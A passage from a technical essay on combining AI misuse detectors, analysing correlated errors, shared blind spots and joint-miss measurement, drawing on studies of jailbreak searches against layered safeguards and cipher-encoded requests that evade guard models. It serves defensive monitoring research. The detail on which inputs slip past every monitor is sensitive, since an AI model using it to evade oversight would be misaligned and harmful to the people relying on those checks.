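The formula comes from survey statistics. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to the errors of nine language models acting as judges and finds that they provide about 2.2 effective votes.

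Large sets are especially sensitive to small correlations, because every detector shares errors with all the others. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a panel of 40 markers, each of which catches 32% of pancreatic cancers at an FPR of 5%. The panel raises an alarm when at least seven markers are high, and its FPR is 1%. If the markers are independent, it catches at least 99% of cancers. An average correlation of 0.05 reduces that to 94%, and 0.15 reduces it to 84%. By the formula, the 40 markers are equivalent to about 14 independent ones at a correlation of 0.05 and about 6 at 0.15. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the panel counts high markers instead of adding scores.

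The effective number also relies on the detectors being interchangeable. A set with three near-copies and one very different detector may have the same average correlation as a set with moderate correlation throughout, but the two sets need different weights. For the first set, the effective number gives at best an approximation of the correct answer, which the matrix formula provides.

### A weaker second detector

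Suppose detector A has d = 2 (AUC 0.921) and detector B has d = 1 (AUC 0.760). The best combination of the two performs as follows.

| Correlation within each class | Weight of B for each unit of A's | Combined AUC | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 49% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.943 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.930 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.921 | 14% |
| 0.7 | −0.31 | 0.929 | 16% |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.943 | 20% |
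| 0.9 | −0.73 | 0.973 | 35% |

At ρ = 0.5, the weaker detector, B, adds nothing. Given A's score on an input, B's expected score is the same whether the input is harmful or benign, because A's gap of 2 between the classes already predicts B's gap of 1. In general, this happens at ρ = d_B/d_A. Equally strong detectors reach that point only at ρ = 1, but the 0.5 needed here, where B is half as strong as A, is a quite ordinary correlation.

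Past that point the AUC rises again, and at ρ = 0.9 the poor detector is far more valuable than an independent detector of the same quality would be. Bansal and Pepe write that this surprised them at first, and they explain it with an example. Suppose a measurement X is the sum of W, an excellent marker of disease that can't be measured directly, and Y, which is unrelated to the disease and so useless alone. Subtracting Y from X recovers W. A patient's baseline level of a marker can work the same way, since it may be uninformative alone but still show how much the current level has changed.

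In misuse detection, A could be a guard model that responds to both harmful intent and technical security vocabulary, while B responds mostly to the vocabulary. If two inputs both score 2 on A, but the first scores 0 on B and the second scores 2, the best weights at ρ = 0.9 (1.1 for A and −0.8 for B) give them combined scores of 2.2 and 0.6. The second input looks like an ordinary question from a security engineer, because its vocabulary explains its high score on A.

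The gain is real in the model, but it depends on B tracking A's noise closely, and that can change. If a service fixes the weights at 1.1 and −0.8 and the correlation then falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the combined AUC is 0.932, still better than A alone. Below a correlation of about 0.77, the combination is worse than A alone, and at 0.5 its AUC is 0.843. A new group of customers could plausibly shift the correlation by that much.

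A change in the attacks can do more harm. Suppose B detects a new kind of misuse as well as A does, with d = 2 on both. Because B's weight is negative, its high scores on these inputs lower the combined score, which then separates them from benign inputs with an AUC of just 0.79, compared with 0.92 for A alone.

Assuming independence is also unsafe here. Weights of 2 and 1 are best at ρ = 0, but they give an AUC of 0.909 if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.886 if it is 0.9, both worse than A alone. If a weak detector is highly correlated with a strong one and that correlation is likely to change, it is probably better to leave the weak one out of the score.

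The weights also have to be estimated from data, and estimates from small samples are poor. Bansal and Pepe looked for useful pairs among antibody measurements from 70 colon cancer patients and 70 people without cancer. One search considered only pairs of the ten markers that did best individually. A broader search considered every pair among 100 markers, so it could find weak markers that work well together. With 70 people to learn from, the broader search produced the better top pair in only 22% of 100 repetitions. After they copied the data set 50 times with a little added noise, it did so in 89%. But copying adds no new patients, and their description suggests that they divided the data after copying. If so, near-copies of the same people appeared in both the training and test halves. The small-sample result is therefore more trustworthy.

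### Correlation in only one class

Two detectors can be nearly independent on harmful inputs and still raise the same false alarms, or the reverse. For a plain average of two detectors with separation d, and correlations ρ₁ among harmful inputs and ρ₀ among benign ones, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(2d / √(4 + 2ρ₀ + 2ρ₁))

This formula depends only on the sum of the two correlations. At a strict operating point, however, the result also depends greatly on which class has the correlation, for example with two detectors that have an AUC of 0.90.

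| ρ₁ (harmful) | ρ₀ (benign) | AUC of the average | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.965 | 82% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.934 | 75% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.934 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.906 | 58% | 11% |
| One detector alone | | 0.900 | 57% | 10% |

Correlation between the detectors' scores on benign inputs makes false alarms coincide, so more benign inputs have a very high average score. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the service has to raise the threshold on the average from 2.19 to 3.01. The mean for harmful inputs is only 1.81, so few of them reach the new threshold. Correlation on harmful inputs doesn't change the threshold, but it spreads their average scores more widely. When the threshold is above their mean, a wider spread puts more of them above it, so recall at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 30% to 35%. At an FPR of 5%, the threshold is below their mean,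 and the same spread lowers recall.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between their jailbreak detectors only on attacks. For a plain average of the detectors' scores at a low FPR, the correlation on benign traffic matters more. It is also easier to measure, because a service can collect plenty of benign traffic.

When the detectors' scores are correlated only among benign inputs, averaging them gives a recall of 4.5%, compared with 10% for one detector alone. The best ranking can't do worse than either detector alone, so a plain average must be the wrong rule here. When the correlations differ between the classes, the squares and products of the scores no longer cancel from the likelihood ratio, so the size of the disagreement between the detectors becomes evidence. If benign scores have a correlation of 0.9 and harmful ones are independent, two benign scores rarely differ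 by much. Flagging every input on which the scores differ by more than 1.47, regardless of how high they are, gives a recall of 30% at an FPR of 0.1%. The full likelihood ratio has a recall of about 40%. If only harmful scores are correlated instead, disagreement suggests that an input is benign, and the best recall is about 41%.

Bansal and Pepe found the same pattern with weaker markers. Their standard marker has an AUC of 0.7 and detects 18% of cases at an FPR of 5%. Adding an independent marker of the same quality raises that to 28%. If the two markers have a correlation of 0.8 among cases and none among controls, the best combination detects 40%. Linear rules performed nearly as well as the best combination when the correlation was below 0.5 and the new marker had an AUC of at least 0.6, but much worse at higher correlations. When the new marker was useless alone, the linear rule did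 worse than the standard marker by itself. Adding the product of the two markers as a term often helped, but at high correlations it closed only part of the gap between the linear rule and the best combination.

A rule that treats disagreement between the detectors as a sign of misuse would be hard to explain to reviewers, and it relies on the normal model even more than a negative weight does. Still, a difference between the two correlations is a good reason to check whether a linear score is losing recall.

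### Shared blind spots

In the normal model, every harmful input has a higher expected score than a benign one. Some misuse may not look unusual to any of the detectors. Suppose a share β of all harmful inputs has exactly the same joint distribution of scores as benign inputs. No rule that uses only those scores can tell the two apart, so a random input from this blind spot ranks above a random benign one half the time, counting ties as half. Even if the detectors rank all other misuse perfectly,

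AUC ≤ (1 − β) × 1 + β × ½ = 1 − β/2

and, by the same reasoning,

recall ≤ 1 − β + β × FPR

If a tenth of all misuse is in the blind spot, the AUC can't exceed 0.95 and recall at an FPR of 0.1% can't exceed about 90%. Adding detectors with the same blind spot doesn't raise either limit. Bansal and Pepe derive the corresponding formula for one marker that responds only to some subtypes of a disease. Even a marker that perfectly detects the 15% of cases it responds to can't catch more than 19.3% of all cases at an FPR of 5%.

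Two detectors can have a seemingly ideal correlation, low or even negative, and still have a shared blind spot. Suppose 45% of harmful inputs are plain requests, 45% are jailbreaks and 10% are of some other kind. Detector A has a separation of 2 on plain requests, detector B has a separation of 2 on jailbreaks, and each has none on the other inputs. Their scores are independent within each kind. Over all the harmful inputs their correlation is −0.41, but neither detector responds to the last 10%, so no combination of them can have an AUC above 0.95. The inputs that only one detector recognises dominate the coefficient.

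The benefit of combining detectors can also differ at the same correlation, depending on what causes it. For example, ten detectors might share a blind spot, each having a separation of 2 on 95% of harmful inputs and none on the other 5%, with independent scores within both groups. Each would have an AUC of 0.90, and any two would have a correlation of about 0.16 among harmful inputs. If scores with that correlation were normally distributed, averaging ten detectors of this quality would give an AUC of 0.999. With the blind spot, no combination can exceed 0.975. A blind spot of 1% would produce a correlation of about 0.04, which a test on a few hundred attacks could not distinguish from zero.

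An exact blind spot is an idealisation. If each detector has a small separation on the hidden inputs, say 0.2, enough detectors can exceed the ceiling, but it would take 100 independent ones to reach a combined separation of 2. One new detector that uses a different signal and has a separation of 2 on those inputs would match all 100.

A measured AUC limits the size of the blind spot, since β can't exceed 2(1 − AUC). At an AUC of 0.98, at most 4% of the harmful test inputs can look benign to every detector, apart from sampling error. Misuse that the test set omits affects neither the AUC nor the correlation.

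## Measuring how often detectors fail together

To use these formulas, a service needs the correlations between its own detectors, which it can only measure by running them on the same inputs. Evaluating each detector separately isn't enough. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful inputs, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

### The procedure

The starting point is a table with one row for each labelled input and one column for each detector's score.

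1. Split the table into harmful and benign inputs, and keep them apart from then on.
2. Within each class, compute the rank correlation for every pair of detectors. This means replacing each score by its rank within the class and taking the ordinary correlation of the ranks.
3. Apply each detector's threshold and mark its errors, which are misses among the harmful inputs and false alarms among the benign ones. For every pair, compute the correlation between the errors, usually written φ (phi).
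4. Count the joint misses directly, and read them.

The rank correlation is the same whether a detector gives probabilities or logits, and it covers the whole range of scores, while φ describes one operating point. φ is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables and can be computed from four counts. Suppose two detectors, A and B, run on 1,000 harmful inputs.

| | B misses | B flags |
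|---|---|---|
| A misses | 55 | 45 |
| A flags | 45 | 855 |

φ = (55 × 855 − 45 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 0.5

Rearranging the definition of φ gives the rate of joint misses in terms of the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here both miss rates are 10%, so the first term is 1% and the second is 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5%. The detectors jointly miss 5.5% of harmful inputs, whereas independent detectors would jointly miss 1%. The second detector still catches 45 of the 100 inputs that the first one missed, but an independent detector would have caught 90. The same identity holds for joint false alarms, with false positive rates in place of miss rates.

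φ has some awkward properties. It can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. If one detector misses 10% of harmful inputs and the other misses 40%, φ can't exceed 0.41, even when the weaker detector misses everything that the stronger one misses. A φ of 0.4 can therefore mean moderate overlap for one pair of detectors and almost complete overlap for another.

φ also cannot replace the correlation between scores. In the normal model, two detectors with a score correlation of 0.5 that each miss 10% of harmful inputs have a φ of 0.25, and both miss the same input 3.2% of the time. Among benign inputs at an FPR of 0.1%, the same score correlation gives a φ of about 0.05. A small φ for false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the benign scores are close to independent, and using it as the score correlation in the formula for the combined separation D would greatly overstate the second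 detector's value.

With three or more detectors, the pairwise figures don't determine how many harmful inputs get past all of them. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of harmful inputs and each pair jointly misses 2%, so φ is 0.11 for every pair. All three may miss the same 2%, or there may be no input that all three miss. Counting joint misses directly resolves this ambiguity. Even that count doesn't exactly give the combined ranking's miss rate, because an input that scores just below every detector's threshold can still get a high combined score.

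Estimating how often detectors fail together also takes a lot of data. If 5 of 100 harmful inputs are joint misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. With 55 joint misses in 1,000, it narrows to between 4% and 7%. Benign inputs are easier to collect, but few of them trigger false alarms at a strict operating point. At an FPR of 0.1%, 10,000 benign inputs produce about ten false alarms for each detector, and two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms would share just one. A usable estimate takes something like the million inputs in the earlier example.

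Wrong labels can make independent detectors look dependent. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of the truly harmful inputs, independently, but 5% of the inputs labelled harmful are actually benign and both detectors correctly pass them. Each detector then appears to miss 14.5%, the two appear to miss 6% jointly, and φ is 0.31. Labelling errors collect among the joint misses, so somebody should read those inputs before drawing conclusions from them.

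### Difficulty alone correlates detectors

Detectors can also fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, as the earlier example of blatant and subtle inputs showed. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they ran several separately written versions of a program side by side, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the best-known test of this hope, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems that took the majority output of three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, though some were worse than some single versions.

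Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independent development doesn't lead to independent failures. In terms of detectors, let θ(x) be the difficulty of a harmful input x, meaning the probability that a detector picked at random from all those that developers might build would miss it. Pick two detectors independently. On any given input their misses are independent, so the probability that both miss x is θ(x)². But inputs differ in difficulty, and averaging over them gives

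P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average miss rate. The first term is what independence predicts, and the variance can't be negative. So the two detectors jointly miss more inputs than independence predicts unless every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, both show tails 26% of the time, although each coin shows tails half the time and independence would give 25%.

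The effect on detectors can be far larger. Suppose 90% of harmful inputs each have a 2% chance of being missed by any given detector, and the other 10% each have an 82% chance.

- Average miss rate: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%
- Joint miss rate: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%
- φ = (0.0676 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.64

This φ is higher than in the example with 1,000 inputs, even though the detectors share no mechanism. Once the difficulty of an input is known, one detector's result on it doesn't help predict the other's. Eckhardt and Lee point out that the average failure rate doesn't determine whether failures are independent, since only the variance in difficulty across inputs matters.

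The model describes the average over pairs of detectors drawn from one population. Two particular detectors can do better, and Eckhardt and Lee note that a given pair might never fail on the same input. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that come from different development methods, and showed that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. If inputs that are hard for one kind of detector need not be hard for the other, each kind has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

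P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance between two detectors' misses can be negative, as it is for the topic classifier and jailbreak detector described earlier. If plain requests and jailbreaks are equally common, both detectors miss 16% of harmful inputs, compared with 25% if their misses were independent.

A joint miss does the same damage whatever caused it, so a service should predict its recall from the full measured rate of joint misses, including the part explained by how hard the inputs are. The cause matters when the service wants to reduce that rate. If two guard models miss the same inputs because their developers trained them on the same data, replacing one of them should help. If almost every available detector would miss those inputs, replacing a guard model will change little, and the service needs either a detector that uses a new kind of information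 or better training on the hard inputs.

### A test on seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate these two causes in defences around language models. They write that nobody had measured whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs. However, Cunningham and colleagues had at least measured the correlation between their detectors on jailbreak attempts.

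They tested seven safeguards. Five can block a prompt: a filter for improbable text, a filter for unusual tokens, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and two probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. The other two change how the protected model answers, either by adding a system prompt that encourages refusal or by running the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and going with the majority. They set the threshold of each filter and probe to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 ordinary instructions. The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small open-weight models from 2023. Llama-2 refuses far more readily than Vicuna.

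Alotaibi and Ahmed drew the harmful inputs from 100 requests, which they call behaviours, in a public benchmark. For each behaviour and each safeguard, an automated search looked for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and draw a harmful answer from the model. They ran every search three times with different random seeds, and another language model graded the answers. They recorded a breach when the search succeeded.

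A breach differs from a miss because it requires both that the safeguard let the prompt through and that the model comply. Two safeguards can therefore have correlated breaches just because the model behind them complies with some requests and refuses others.

The safeguards also faced different prompts, because the search started from a common set and then adapted its prompts to each safeguard. Correlating the breaches shows whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviours, but not whether they fail on the same prompt, which the joint-miss identity requires. Two safeguards could both be breached on a behaviour by prompts that the other would have caught. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work confused these two kinds of shared failure.

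### Failing on the same behaviours

Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ for Vicuna ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The two probes had the highest value, possibly because probes on the same network share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and breaches were correlated between runs because some behaviours are easier to elicit from the model than others. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. About 74% of attempts breached the undefended model, so the mean φ implies that a behaviour breached in one run had about a 90% chance of being breached in another, compared with about 28% for a behaviour that was not breached in the first.

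No pair stands out against this baseline. Five of the 15 pairs have a φ above 0.620, by at most 0.026. That excess is small given that the three baseline figures differ by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair is 0.34 wide. No pair stood out under a second kind of attack either. The safeguards are clearly not independent, since a φ of 0.6 is far from zero, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pair is responsible for the dependence.

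This result is less surprising given that five of the six safeguards other than the guard model left the attack's success rate within the confidence interval for the undefended model. The ten pairs among those five have an average φ of 0.614, almost exactly the baseline, as one would expect if the safeguards had little effect and each search amounted to another attack on the bare model. The other five pairs each include the safeguard that alters copies of the prompt, which reduced breaches somewhat, to 65%. Their φ values are all lower, between 0.488 and 0.553. The experiment therefore shows the danger of interpreting φ without a baseline, but it provides little evidence about detectors that work.

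The guard model was the only safeguard that worked well, with breaches on 3% of attempts. Its φ with the other safeguards is between 0.014 and 0.110, but these small values don't show that it fails independently, because φ has a low maximum when breach rates are far apart. The improbable-text filter was breached on 72% of attempts, so its φ with the guard model can't exceed about 0.11. The measured value is 0.110, which means that nearly every behaviour breached behind the guard model was also breached behind the filter. This is weak evidence of dependence, because there were only about nine such breaches in 300 attempts.

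Alotaibi and Ahmed then asked how much of the association comes from difficulty, which they measured as the share of undefended runs in which each behaviour was breached. Adjusting for it reduced the mean φ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Their second method fits a statistical version of Eckhardt and Lee's model:

logit P(breach) = α + u

where α depends only on the safeguard and u only on the behaviour. In this model two safeguards fail independently once the behaviour is fixed. The fitted u has a standard deviation of 2.73, which is very large. If a safeguard is breached half the time on a behaviour of average difficulty, it is breached 94% of the time on one that is a standard deviation easier and 6% of the time on one that is a standard deviation harder. This spread alone would produce a mean φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

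On Llama-2, the first method attributed only 34% of the association to difficulty, with φ falling from 0.285 to 0.187. The baseline comparison was unreliable there because the undefended model was breached on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, so φ shifts a lot when a few of them change between runs. After two runs, the baseline was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run added baseline figures of 0.237 and 0.171, which undid that confirmation. This design needs at least three runs, and probably more.

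### Detectors that block nothing

To find out whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all the searches in one replicate and ran every safeguard and the undefended model on each of them. The results for Vicuna were as follows.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | φ with no defence | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
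| Probe, early layer | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Unusual-token filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Probe, middle layer | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| System prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Altered copies | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |
| No defence | 0 | | 73.5% |

The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of 1.000 with each other because neither blocked a single prompt. The model gave the same answers it would have given with no safeguard, so the breaches were identical. Each safeguard therefore also has a φ of 1.000 with having no defence, and the φ between them doesn't show that one duplicates the other.

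The same effect explains most of the other pairs. For 18 of the 21, the φ between the two safeguards is within 0.040 of the smaller of their φ values in the table. The pairwise figures therefore mainly reflect how much each safeguard changes the model's answers at its chosen threshold, and contain almost no information about whether two detection methods are similar.

The problem takes a different form if a team counts misses instead of breaches. A detector that flags nothing misses every harmful input, so its errors don't vary and φ is zero divided by zero. This produces an error message rather than the misleading 1.000, which appears when the outcome includes the model's own behaviour. Checking how many inputs each detector flags reveals the problem in both cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed also recommend including the undefended model in any comparison like this.

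The number of blocked prompts can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with no defence was still 0.965 because almost everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its φ with no defence was 0.520, so it did stop prompts that would have worked. This agrees with the finding in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that monitors do better on requests the protected model refuses. A service that mainly aims to prevent harmful answers should count joint misses separately for the harmful inputs that its model answered.

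Rank correlations would have helped here, because a probe that blocks nothing at its threshold still gives each prompt a score that can be compared with another detector's. Alotaibi and Ahmed worked with breaches and blocks, so their results don't show whether the scores of their inactive detectors were related, or whether a combined score could have used them.

### How far the results carry

One hundred behaviours is a small sample for estimating correlations, so the intervals are wide. The comparison on shared prompts comes from a single replicate, so its noise is unknown. Grading added more noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same answer to the same grader twice, the two verdicts on whether there had been a breach differed in 4.7% of cases. Two full gradings of identical answers correlated at φ = 0.926, so no pair of safeguards could reliably score higher.

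They also had one of the two authors label 618 answers, mostly ones that were hard for the grader, without seeing its labels. If this person's labels are correct, the grader found only 69% of the breaches in the sample. Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones lowered the baseline from 0.620 to 0.594, and then none of the 15 pairs exceeded it. The main conclusion holds despite the noise, but comparisons between individual pairs probably don't.

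The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna-7B because it is weakly trained to refuse, and a correlation between failures can't be measured without failures. They say the method works only where defences are weak. A company with good detectors would need many more attacks to learn anything from φ, and the experiment doesn't indicate what value it would find. The figures also come from only one attack. On unmodified harmful prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 and the guard model blocked 98, so a test on those prompts alone would have made both detectors look effective, although only one was effective on the attacked prompts.

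### Panels of language models as judges

Larger measurements of dependence exist for language models that judge text. Their task is different from misuse detection, and nobody is trying to fool them, but guard models are also language models that judge text.

Kohli found that nine model judges from seven developers were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people. They were wrong on about a third of the items, and the mean φ between their errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but more than 99.9% would be expected if their errors were independent.

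Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation. Pairs from the same developer had a φ of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a φ of 0.60.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two answers. The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two prompts. Their mean error correlation was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56. They made few errors, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between the study's six frontier judges and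 the small judges averaged only 0.07, so a weaker model can still add independent information.

They also show that an average correlation can mislead. In one experiment they reversed the reference labels of up to 20% of the items, choosing items where judges with a strong position bias had voted for the answer that the reversal made wrong. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would normally suggest a more independent panel, but accuracy among the decisions with the strongest majorities dropped to 79%. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single coefficient could describe coincident failures. For a set of detectors, the full table of pairwise correlations is safer to use than its average.

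### Why the studies disagree about difficulty

Both panel studies conclude that difficulty explains little of the dependence. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling removes every link between the judges except the one through difficulty, and it reduced the mean φ from 0.391 to 0.060, about 15% of its original value. By another measure, difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between frontier judges went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one data set and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another, safety-related one. Alotaibi and Ahmed, by contrast, attributed 71% of the dependence to difficulty on Vicuna.

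Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each study measured difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the success of the same attack on the same model without a safeguard. Since most of their safeguards did little, this measure was nearly the same as the outcome they were trying to explain, so it would naturally explain much of it. Kohli used disagreement among people, but items that divide people may not confuse language models. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of the small open-weight judges. These were almost unrelated to the frontier judges' errors, so adjusting for them couldn't remove much of the dependence between the frontier judges.

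Sorting items into only a few difficulty groups also hides part of the effect of difficulty, because items in the same group can still differ greatly. With ten groups instead of Kohli's three, the share of the accuracy gap that difficulty explained doubled to 13.5%.

Kohli's judges and Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards may also really differ in how often they fail together. Language models learn from much the same text, and Kohli's judges shared a bias. On about half of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, they saw a contradiction that the human majority did not. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards worked in different ways, and only the two probes shared training data. A set of guard models trained on similar data would presumably be closer to the judges in this respect, but neither kind of study has tested one.

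In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input's difficulty is the probability that a detector drawn from some population misses it. If the population consists of language models with the same bias, that bias counts as difficulty, which then explains all of the correlation between their misses. If the population also includes human reviewers and probes, the same bias counts as a flaw that the language models share. A percentage "explained by difficulty" therefore means little unless the population is specified.

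For a service, the natural population is the set of detectors it could use. To examine two of them, it can run several others on the same harmful inputs and measure each input's difficulty as the share of those others that miss it. It can then recompute φ for the pair within groups of inputs of similar difficulty. If φ falls close to zero, the pair's joint misses are mostly inputs that the alternatives miss too, so replacing one of the two with an alternative is unlikely to help much. If φ stays high, the two detectors share a weakness that the alternatives lack, and a replacement is worth trying.

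## Choosing detectors that fail on different inputs

A service can rarely test every available detector, so it helps to know in advance which ones are likely to fail on the same inputs. The most likely causes of shared failures are overlapping training data, a shared base model, labels from the same source, and reading the same part of the conversation. The evidence on how much each one matters is uneven.

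### Training data and base models

Few studies directly measure how shared training data affects guard models. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues, without measurements, that models from different makers can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so a guard may be less independent than it looks.

There is more data on general language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. They also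 estimated how much this agreement rises when the two models have something in common.

| Feature of the pair | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Choosing a model from another developer reduces the agreement only slightly, and choosing two very accurate models can increase it by more than that. Developers' names are also an unreliable guide to which models will agree. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

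These figures don't carry over directly to detectors. A detector has only two possible verdicts, so two detectors that are both wrong on an input always agree, and the useful measure is how often both are wrong. In another experiment, closer to the detector case, Kim and colleagues had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then correlated the gaps between the models' ratings and human ones. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different developers, and a shared developer added 0.02, which could be chance. Some of the 0.65 is probably an artefact, because both gaps use the same human rating, so a mistake in that rating shifts both in the same direction.

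On this evidence, a service choosing between two otherwise equal detectors should prefer the one with a different base model, but shouldn't give up much quality for it. A service that trains its own detectors has more control because it can collect attacks and benign requests from different sources for each detector.

### Labels from a shared source

Developers sometimes train one detector on another's output. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a large classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, instead of the yes-or-no labels that came with their synthetic data. A detector trained this way learns its teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher passes some kind of misuse, the probe learns to pass it too. They report that the original labels led to similar performance, which doesn't imply similar errors. A developer can therefore probably avoid this source of dependence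 without losing much performance.

A shared grader causes a different problem by distorting the test. Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade other models' answers and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. When the grader and the model being graded made the same mistake, the grader marked the wrong answer as right.

The equivalent error in misuse detection can hide a detector's failures. Suppose a guard model misses 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs, and a grader built on the same base model wrongly labels 50 of those 100 as benign. The test now contains 950 harmful inputs, of which the guard misses 50, so its miss rate appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. A second detector that correctly flags the 50 mislabeled inputs would be scored as raising 50 false alarms. The service would then be likely to reject it, even though it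 catches harmful inputs that the guard misses.

Shared grading can also inflate correlations. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader from another developer judged 167 of those to be breaches. Counting all 240 as non-breaches would have raised the baseline correlation between runs with no safeguard from 0.620 to 0.685, and the increase would have come entirely from the grading.

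The remedy is to use a grader unrelated to any of the candidate detectors and to have people check a sample of its labels. That sample should include inputs that the grader and all the detectors label benign, because misuse that they all miss would otherwise go unnoticed.

### What each detector reads

Guard models from different developers all read text, and some attacks make the text hard to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason step by step, compares guard models on several kinds of attack. On requests in a cipher or similar encoding, two of the best guard models, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B, had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% when they judged the final replies. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 100%.) The scores don't show whether the two guards fail on the same replies, but both make enough errors that many could be shared.

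Probes may do better on such inputs, because the protected model has to decode a request before it can answer it, and its activations can reflect the decoded meaning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on ordinary models still separated harmful exchanges from benign ones, with an AUC of about 0.989, when applied to copies fine-tuned to use ciphers. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a probe is a sensible partner for a text classifier.

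Giving each detector a different part of the conversation can create a shared blind spot. An earlier version of Anthropic's system had one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the reply, so neither could recognise harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that reads the reply in the context of the prompt. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about 4 in the second test, so the improvement could be chance. The reasoning behind the change is still sound, and at least one detector in any set should read the whole exchange.

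### A probe and a classifier against two classifiers

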